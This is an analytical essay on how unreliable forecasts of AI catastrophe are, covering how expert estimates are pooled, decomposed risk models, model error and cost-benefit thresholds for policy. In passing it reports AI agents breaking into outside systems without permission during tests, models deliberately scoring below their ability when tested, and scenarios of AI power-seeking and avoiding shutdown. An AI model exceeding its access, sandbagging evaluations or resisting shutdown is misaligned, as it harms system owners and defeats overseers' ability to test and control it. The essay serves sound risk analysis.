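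Such a result was likely even if one side understood the long-run danger much better. Experts and superforecasters disagreed strongly about extinction but gave similar answers to many short-range questions, so their scores could not differ much. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and luck affects any score based on so few questions. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a weak relationship could easily have gone undetected.

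Participants' estimates of the probability of disaster from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens were also highly correlated. Some of the disagreement about AI therefore probably reflects different views of how fragile the world is in general. Forecasts of benchmark scores do not test those views.

### How the pooling rule changes the answer

When estimates differ this much, the method of combining them can affect the combined estimate more than any of the evidence does. Suppose five experts estimate a risk at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 20 percent. The mean is 5.2 percent and the median is 1 percent. A third method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. This geometric mean of odds is about 0.0067, which converts back to a probability of about 0.7 percent.

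The table shows what happens when one expert changes their mind.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Lowest estimate falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 5.2% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Highest estimate rises from 20% to 50% | 11.2% | 1% | 0.9% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the estimates of the most worried people. In this example, the highest estimate alone contributes 77 percent of it. The geometric mean is sensitive to the estimates of the most skeptical people, and a single answer of zero, which some XPT participants gave, would reduce it to zero. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are.

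The mean is the right pooling rule if one of the experts has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that expert. The geometric mean is more suitable if each expert has a different but equally good piece of evidence and the errors are about as likely to be tenfold too high as tenfold too low. The median is sensible when some answers may be careless. The XPT results are medians, so comparing them with the mean of another survey is partly a comparison of two pooling rules.

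A larger panel will not necessarily help. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) studied decades of expert point forecasts from several fields, all of quantities whose true values later became known. The errors had very fat tails, meaning that enormous errors were much more common than a bell curve would predict. With such errors, one new outlier can shift an average that had seemed to be settling. In the extreme case of the Cauchy distribution, the average of 1,000 draws is as unpredictable as a single draw. Cooke found that adding experts, or making a panel more diverse, made averages of point forecasts worse.

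This result does not apply directly to the surveys above, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The mean of many stated probabilities therefore converges, though possibly to the wrong value. Cooke's warning matters more for quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of deaths from an attack. He also found that larger and more diverse panels were more accurate when the experts gave probabilities for a range of values, and that weighting experts by their past performance helped further. Nobody can weight experts this way for extinction forecasts, because there are no resolved cases.

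### Estimates built from parts

Forecasters can also break a catastrophe into steps, as engineers do with fault trees. A well-known example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the danger from AI systems that seek power. His first four steps, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, were:

- Building AI systems that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable by 2070 (65 percent).
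- People have strong incentives to build and use them (80 percent).
- Making them safe is much harder than making dangerous ones that look attractive to use (40 percent).
- Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do more than about $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).

Multiplying these four probabilities gives 13.5 percent. Raising each one by 10 percentage points would give 25 percent, and lowering each by 10 points would give 6 percent. The calculation shows which beliefs lead to the total, but all four probabilities are judgments rather than measurements.

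Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also produce an estimate that is far too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages. As titotal explains, Silver's likely mistake was to ignore how closely the stages were linked. A candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was more likely than not to survive the later ones.

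For biological attacks, a simple model multiplies the number of serious attempts each year by the chance that an attempt produces a working pathogen, and then by the chance that its release causes a catastrophe. With made-up values of 2 attempts, 1 percent and 10 percent, the annual risk is about 0.2 percent. If AI raises the chance of producing a pathogen from 1 to 1.5 percent, the risk rises to 0.3 percent. If AI also persuades more people to try, tripling the number of attempts, the risk rises to 0.9 percent.

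Researchers can measure one of these effects in a laboratory by giving a random half of a group of novices access to AI and counting how many in each half complete harmless versions of the necessary tasks. If few novices succeed, the trial must be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent, the researchers would need about 435 people in each half. With 75 in each, they would usually miss it, so a finding of no significant difference would not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

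No laboratory trial can measure how many people want to carry out an attack or how AI affects that number. According to NDTV, Anthropic and Google have disclosed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons. Such reports show that some people try, but they leave out undetected attempts and don't establish how many of those people could have succeeded. Any estimate of the chance that a released pathogen would kill millions is also a guess, because there are few past cases. The XPT superforecasters gave a 0.8 percent probability that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that is another judgment, subject to all the problems above.

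Models of cyber harm have better data, since attacks happen constantly and testers can measure how well AI systems break into practice networks. The guesswork is in extrapolating from ordinary attacks to a catastrophe. Suppose that, on average, one attack a year costs at least $1 billion, and that the frequency of attacks costing at least S is proportional to 1/S^0.7, the pattern that Sornette and colleagues found for nuclear accidents. The chance of at least one attack costing $100 billion or more within five years is then 18 percent. If the exponent is 1, the chance is 5 percent. Even a long list of billion-dollar attacks might not be enough to tell which exponent is right, and neither calculation allows for AI changing the pattern.

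Terrorism data give a more extreme example. Researchers listed more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls followed a similar curve. When titotal extended the curve to the whole human population, it implied a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years, a number he advises readers not to take seriously. The recorded death tolls span about three powers of ten, and the extension adds seven more. The curve's exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven powers of ten that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

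### The unauthorized actions of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and other developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems without permission during tests, according to the Los Angeles Times and insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. The probabilities in the tables above are all for events far more harmful than these break-ins.

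Many people had warned for years that AI systems might do harmful things while pursuing the goals their users gave them. These warnings deserve some credit for describing the right kind of behavior. But a warning without a date or a probability cannot be scored, and it would not have been proved wrong if nothing had happened in 2026.

Among the forecasts that gave a probability, the follow-up study's question about METR matches the incidents most closely. The skeptics put the chance at about 1 percent by 2030. The incidents match the question only partly, because it required evidence that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and an agent can break into a computer without being able to do all three. The incidents therefore make the skeptics' 1 percent look less plausible but do not show that it was wrong. The skeptics said that even a finding that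 met every condition would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe only to about 1 percent, a twentieth of the concerned group's estimate.

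## What an unreliable record implies for policy on AI

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary enormously, and nobody can check them against outcomes. Some people conclude that governments should ignore these estimates, because forecasts of other rare disasters have done so badly. Their argument has four premises:

1. Institutions have a poor record of forecasting rare, high-stakes events.
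2. Forecasts of catastrophe from AI are probably at least as unreliable.
3. Governments should not base costly policies on unreliable numbers.
4. A government without a reliable number should act as if the risk were negligible.

If all four claims are true, governments should take no costly action against catastrophic risks from AI. The evidence mostly supports the claims about unreliability, but a risk is not negligible just because estimates of it are unreliable.

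### Why failure on recessions is weak evidence about AI

Economic forecasters have done worst on timing. A year ahead, participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters knew roughly how often GDP declined, but not when the next decline would come.

A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety mostly needs to know whether the risk is nearer 0.01 percent or 10 percent. Economists can answer that kind of question about recessions because they have a long record of past ones. AI forecasters have no such record, so they lack the information that economists used most successfully.

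| | Recessions | AI benchmark scores | Catastrophe from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Every quarter or year | Within months or a few years | None |
| Model of causes | Several, none dependable a year ahead | Trends, but no tested theory | Arguments and chains of judgments |
| Reference class | Hundreds of past cases | Many earlier benchmarks | No agreed class |
| Incentives | Fear of false alarms, pressure to agree with others | Scores and reputation, at least in tournaments | Almost no penalty for being wrong |

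Someone who predicts extinction by 2100 is unlikely ever to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast, whereas an economist who wrongly predicts a recession may be embarrassed within a year or two. Experts also choose whether to give a number. At a June 2026 panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Philip Tetlock said that well-known experts have little reason to give one, because they can lose status by being wrong and gain almost none by being right. The people who publish estimates may therefore differ from those who don't.

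These are good reasons to distrust precise estimates of catastrophe from AI, but they don't depend on how well economists have predicted recessions. Forecasts of AI capabilities can be judged by forecasters' record on AI itself, and most forecasters have recently expected too little progress.

### Whether the estimates are too high or too low

Unreliable forecasts can understate a risk as well as overstate it. Growth forecasts were far too optimistic before recessions, and NASA's managers greatly understated the risk of losing a Shuttle. But no recession followed the warnings of 2022–23. In Friedman's study of military officers and officials, statements they thought unlikely were true more often than they expected, and statements they thought likely were true less often.

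Forecasts with very low or very high probabilities have often been too extreme. Part of this pattern may come from how people pick cases, since investigators study risk estimates more closely when a spacecraft breaks up than when it lands safely. But Friedman's study found the same pattern without selecting cases by outcome.

If the pattern holds for AI, it is a reason to doubt estimates of both one in a million and 90 percent. It does little to show whether the superforecasters' 0.38 percent or the AI experts' 3 percent is closer to the truth.

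### The case against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways: by citing past cases, by deducing it from a trusted theory, or by asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. They think all three fail for extinction from AI. They do not base this argument on recessions.

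Some forecasts can draw on closer past cases than others. Car insurers can choose between several groups of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on the choice. Political events are harder to match to past cases. Tetlock's example is a Greek exit from the euro, which a forecaster could treat as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

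A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Researchers can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but these comparisons are shaky and do not address whether people would keep control.

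The remaining basis for a forecast is judgment. The middle half of the AI experts in the XPT gave estimates from 0.25 to 12 percent for extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. They also argue that no track record could show whose judgment to trust. Their thought experiment about scoring overstates the statistical difficulty, but they are right that nobody has a record on similar events.

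Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe that AI will change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can become a sign of commitment to the cause. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, so people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. They then see little evidence that could change their minds. Later forecasters could also anchor on the published XPT medians, especially if organizers again reward people for predicting one another's answers.

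These are plausible sources of bias, but nobody has measured how much they raise the estimates. Selection could also lower them, since people who think AI is extremely dangerous may refuse to help build it. The overlap with effective altruism applies more to the XPT's experts than to its superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more if they had to choose, but they wrote in 2024, before the results on AI progress came in.

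Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument applies whichever way the forecasts are biased. They hold that a government must be able to explain its policies to the people those policies burden, and should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their main example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden the companies and researchers who use such models. An insurer can explain a high premium with accident data, but a government could only tell these people that some experts are worried. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies or academics using the same forecasts.

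Narayanan and Kapoor also support some forecasting for policy. Benchmark scores and economic effects are neither unique nor rare, so a forecaster who has predicted them well has shown relevant skill. The difficulty is defining the outcome. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96 percent but thought it meant little for policy. They would prefer forecasts of how AI changes people's work, or of how much armies spend on it.

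The record since then supports this advice. People can measure and learn from the errors in forecasts of AI progress, which they cannot do with forecasts of extinction. But many of those errors were underestimates, so even a government that used only the forecasts Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would have reason to prepare for faster progress than forecasters expect.

### Uncertainty in both directions

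A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objects that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor end the essay by claiming that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. This is also a prediction about an unprecedented event, with no reference class or tested theory to support it. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

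Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this objection in a footnote. They accept that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set those reasons aside because the people who want to restrict freedom rely on high estimates. In their view, those people must prove their case, which includes answering concerns about bias. Narayanan and Kapoor would apply the same scrutiny to possible underestimates if someone used low estimates to justify restrictions.

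This is a reasonable rule for laws that restrict what people may do, but it does not show that the risk is low. It also treats the absence of a law as the neutral option. Someone who thinks AI companies are putting everyone in danger could reply that the companies should have to prove their products safe, as drug makers do. When the evidence is this weak, whichever side has to prove its case will usually lose.

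*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that cost-benefit analysis often has to use imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgment, because doing nothing is also an option. The engineers who worried about Challenger, for example, had no large statistical trials to rely on. A government that leaves AI unregulated has still made a decision, which makes sense only if the risk is low enough or regulation would not reduce it.

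Supporters of explicit probabilities add that words would be worse. Tetlock told the Harvard panel that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20 to an 80 percent chance. Numbers also let researchers measure how much new evidence would change someone's mind. In the follow-up study, the skeptics' answers showed that one finding about AI systems evading control would make them ten times as worried, which researchers could not have learned if the skeptics had only called the risk "very low".

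But people can misread numbers too. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this bewildered experts, and that they would reserve the label for estimates about a thousand times lower. A number therefore needs an explanation of what it covers and what evidence supports it.

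Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, and their opponents need not believe that the current estimates are accurate. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a government may impose large burdens because of such estimates.

### Allowing for a flawed model

Someone who calculates that a disaster is extremely unlikely may have made a mistake in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full risk is

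total risk = (risk if the model is right × chance it is right) + (risk if the model is wrong × chance it is wrong).

Suppose a model puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. There is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong, and in that case the risk is 1 percent. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000.

This total is 100 times the model's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of error, so lowering the model's estimate would hardly change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example, in which a physicist mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The chance of a mistake in the physics must be far greater than that.

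A 1 percent chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though patients' lives depend on the dose. One safety analysis for an earlier accelerator had about 30 steps. Even if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

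Experts have made large errors of this kind. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The earlier accelerator had run for five years before anyone noticed a gap in its safety case. The analysts had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that natural particle collisions were safe. But people can only observe a planet that has survived, so they would have seen the same evidence even if such collisions often destroyed planets.

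Uncertainty about a model could also mean the risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher, so allowing for error raises the estimate. The same reasoning lowers an extremely high estimate. The table applies the formula to four estimates, assuming a 1 percent risk if the model is wrong.

| Original estimate | Total with a 1 percent chance of error | Total with a 50 percent chance of error |
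|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 0.38% | 0.39% | 0.69% |
| 3% | 2.98% | 2% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 25.5% |

A small chance of error matters only for the lowest estimate, but a large one pulls every estimate toward the 1 percent risk assumed if the model is faulty. That 1 percent is a guess. If it were 0.01 percent, a 50 percent chance of error would lower the estimate of 0.38 percent to about 0.2 percent. The formula therefore cannot produce a trustworthy risk estimate for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong.

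The formula is more useful for testing claims that the risk is tiny than for adjusting survey answers. Someone who argues that the risk is one in a million, but admits a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, must also believe that the risk would be below about 1 in 10,000 if the argument were flawed, and must defend that belief separately. A careful forecaster answering a survey has already allowed for being wrong, so adjusting the answer again would count the same doubt twice.

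Ord and colleagues also consider whether their argument proves too much, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works less well for AI, because most people who worry about advanced AI think building it is more dangerous than not building it, while Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting it would be more dangerous.

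Analysts can reduce the chance of error by having other people repeat the calculation, or by adding independent arguments that would still hold if the main one failed. They can also check whether their model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. For AI, this check would require forecasts of smaller incidents and good records of how often they happen.

### When the disagreement matters

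A government does not always need to know which estimate is right. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, its expected benefit is the probability of the disaster, p, multiplied by L. The precaution is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

L includes only the part of the loss that the precaution would prevent. If a policy costs 2 units and would prevent a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 0.2 percent. If it would prevent only a tenth of that loss, the threshold rises to 2 percent.

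The table compares three policies using the XPT medians for extinction from AI by 2100. The example is simplified and its costs are invented. Each policy would prevent a loss of 1,000 units.

| Cost of policy | Threshold | Superforecasters (0.38%) | AI experts (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | Act | Act |
| 10 | 1% | Do not act | Act |
| 50 | 5% | Do not act | Do not act |

At a threshold of 0.2 percent both estimates justify the policy, and at 5 percent neither does, so the disagreement is irrelevant in both cases. At 1 percent the disagreement determines whether the policy is justified, so a better estimate would be valuable.

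Even then, the government can give weight to both groups. Suppose it believes that one of the two medians is correct and gives the experts a probability w of being right. The risk is then 3w + 0.38(1 − w) percent, which exceeds 1 percent when w is above about 24 percent. If the government thinks the superforecasters are three times as likely to be right as the experts, w is 25 percent, which is just enough to justify the policy.

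People disagree about the loss as well as the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if extinction counts as the loss of everyone who might ever live, the threshold falls almost to zero and preventing extinction takes priority over everything else. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. That is true of most survey results, but critics dispute them.

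Even leaving out future generations, a 0.38 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, so a policy that reliably removed the risk would be worth enormous sacrifices. It is harder to establish whether any policy would do so. Cutting the risk by a tenth would save about three million lives in expectation, but a mistaken policy that raised it by a tenth would cause as many expected deaths. For extinction, evidence about a policy's effects may matter more than deciding whether the risk is 0.38 or 3 percent.

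The published estimates are poorly suited to this calculation because the rule requires an estimate of the risk without the policy, while forecasters usually estimate what will happen, including how governments respond. Some of the concerned experts in the follow-up study lowered their estimates because the issue had started to get policymakers' attention. If governments then relaxed because the estimates had fallen, that reason for lowering them would no longer hold.

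According to another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, this problem is worse for AI than for asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an impact assuming nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies already make their systems more controllable in order to sell them. Forecasters could still compare specific policies, for example by estimating the risk with and without a licensing law. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, similarly said at the Harvard panel that researchers should start from the questions policymakers care about.

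### Planning without a single probability

Governments and companies already use several methods that do not require an agreed probability of catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of them but makes no specific policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed, including Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer. The report's central problem is the "evidence dilemma": governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

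The review includes probabilities for AI progress. For example, AI forecasting experts gave a 20 percent chance, and superforecasters an 8 percent chance, that six years of progress would soon happen in two. It describes loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, and explains why experts disagree about it.

It also presents four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD developed and considered plausible. Progress could stall, slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate until AI systems match or surpass people at mental work. Scenarios help a government notice a plan that works in only one future. A plan to retrain workers over ten years, for instance, might suit slow progress but fail if progress accelerates.

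But scenarios without probabilities give little guidance on how much to spend on each possibility, and they can go out of date quickly. In the stalled scenario, AI capabilities remain largely unchanged after 2025, but the best FrontierMath score had more than doubled by September 2026, so that scenario already looks wrong as written. Bengio and colleagues calculated that, on the trend up to 2025, AI would complete software tasks lasting several hours with an 80 percent success rate by 2027. METR's measurements had already passed three hours by May 2026. A government that still gave the four scenarios equal weight would be ignoring good evidence.

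AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which typically say what a company will do if its tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. For example, a company might restrict access to a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, without first having to estimate the chance of an attack. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

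This approach has the advantage of responding to something testers can observe, but it depends on reliable tests. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and in experiments some have deliberately scored below their ability. The frameworks also differ in the risks they cover and the actions they require, and Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well the frameworks work in practice. Companies under competitive pressure may be tempted to set their thresholds too high.

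Capability thresholds also require judgments about probability. A company that restricts one ability and allows another has implicitly judged the first too risky. Some companies assess only how much a new model adds to the risk from existing models. If each release is allowed to raise the risk by 10 percent, ten permitted releases could multiply it by about 2.6.

A numerical risk limit makes the judgment explicit, as Ord and colleagues illustrate with the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and a disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15 percent. They doubted that anyone could justify a figure that low without further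 work.

AI developers would have even more trouble showing that they met such a limit. Mature industries such as aviation can often meet numerical reliability standards, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behavior. By the rule of three, showing from experience alone that an annual risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 independent years without an accident. Limits are more practical for frequent, smaller failures, which testers can count. For catastrophes, a limit would mainly make developers set out their reasoning, and regulators would need to treat the resulting number with caution.

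Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Reporting requirements are a good example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for more transparency from leading developers and for reporting systems that produce evidence about risks. Such reports would help regulators deal with ordinary fraud and software failures, and give forecasters some of the feedback they lack. Stronger protection for power grids and hospitals is another example, because it would help against human hackers as well as AI systems.

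Under the cost-loss rule, a policy whose other benefits cover its cost has a threshold of zero, so it can be justified without agreement on the probability of catastrophe. Disaster preparation can work similarly. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, told the Harvard panel that disaster managers should judge success by the harm they avoid. Preparations that cut a disaster's death toll from 100,000 to 4,000 do a great deal of good even though they don't prevent the disaster. This standard is less helpful for extinction, which would leave no survivors.

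Policies that are worthwhile at every estimate of the risk are a sensible place to start, but they may be far from enough if the risk is high. Reporting rules, for example, would not stop a company from building a dangerous system. A government that adopted only such policies would in effect be acting on the low estimates. Governments still have to decide whether to adopt measures with major drawbacks, such as limits on open models. A developer cannot recall an open model after releasing it, so a government that waits for better evidence could be too late to restrict it. But a ban would take useful tools away from researchers and small companies, perhaps for no benefit. The decision depends partly on the probability of serious harm, which nobody can estimate well.
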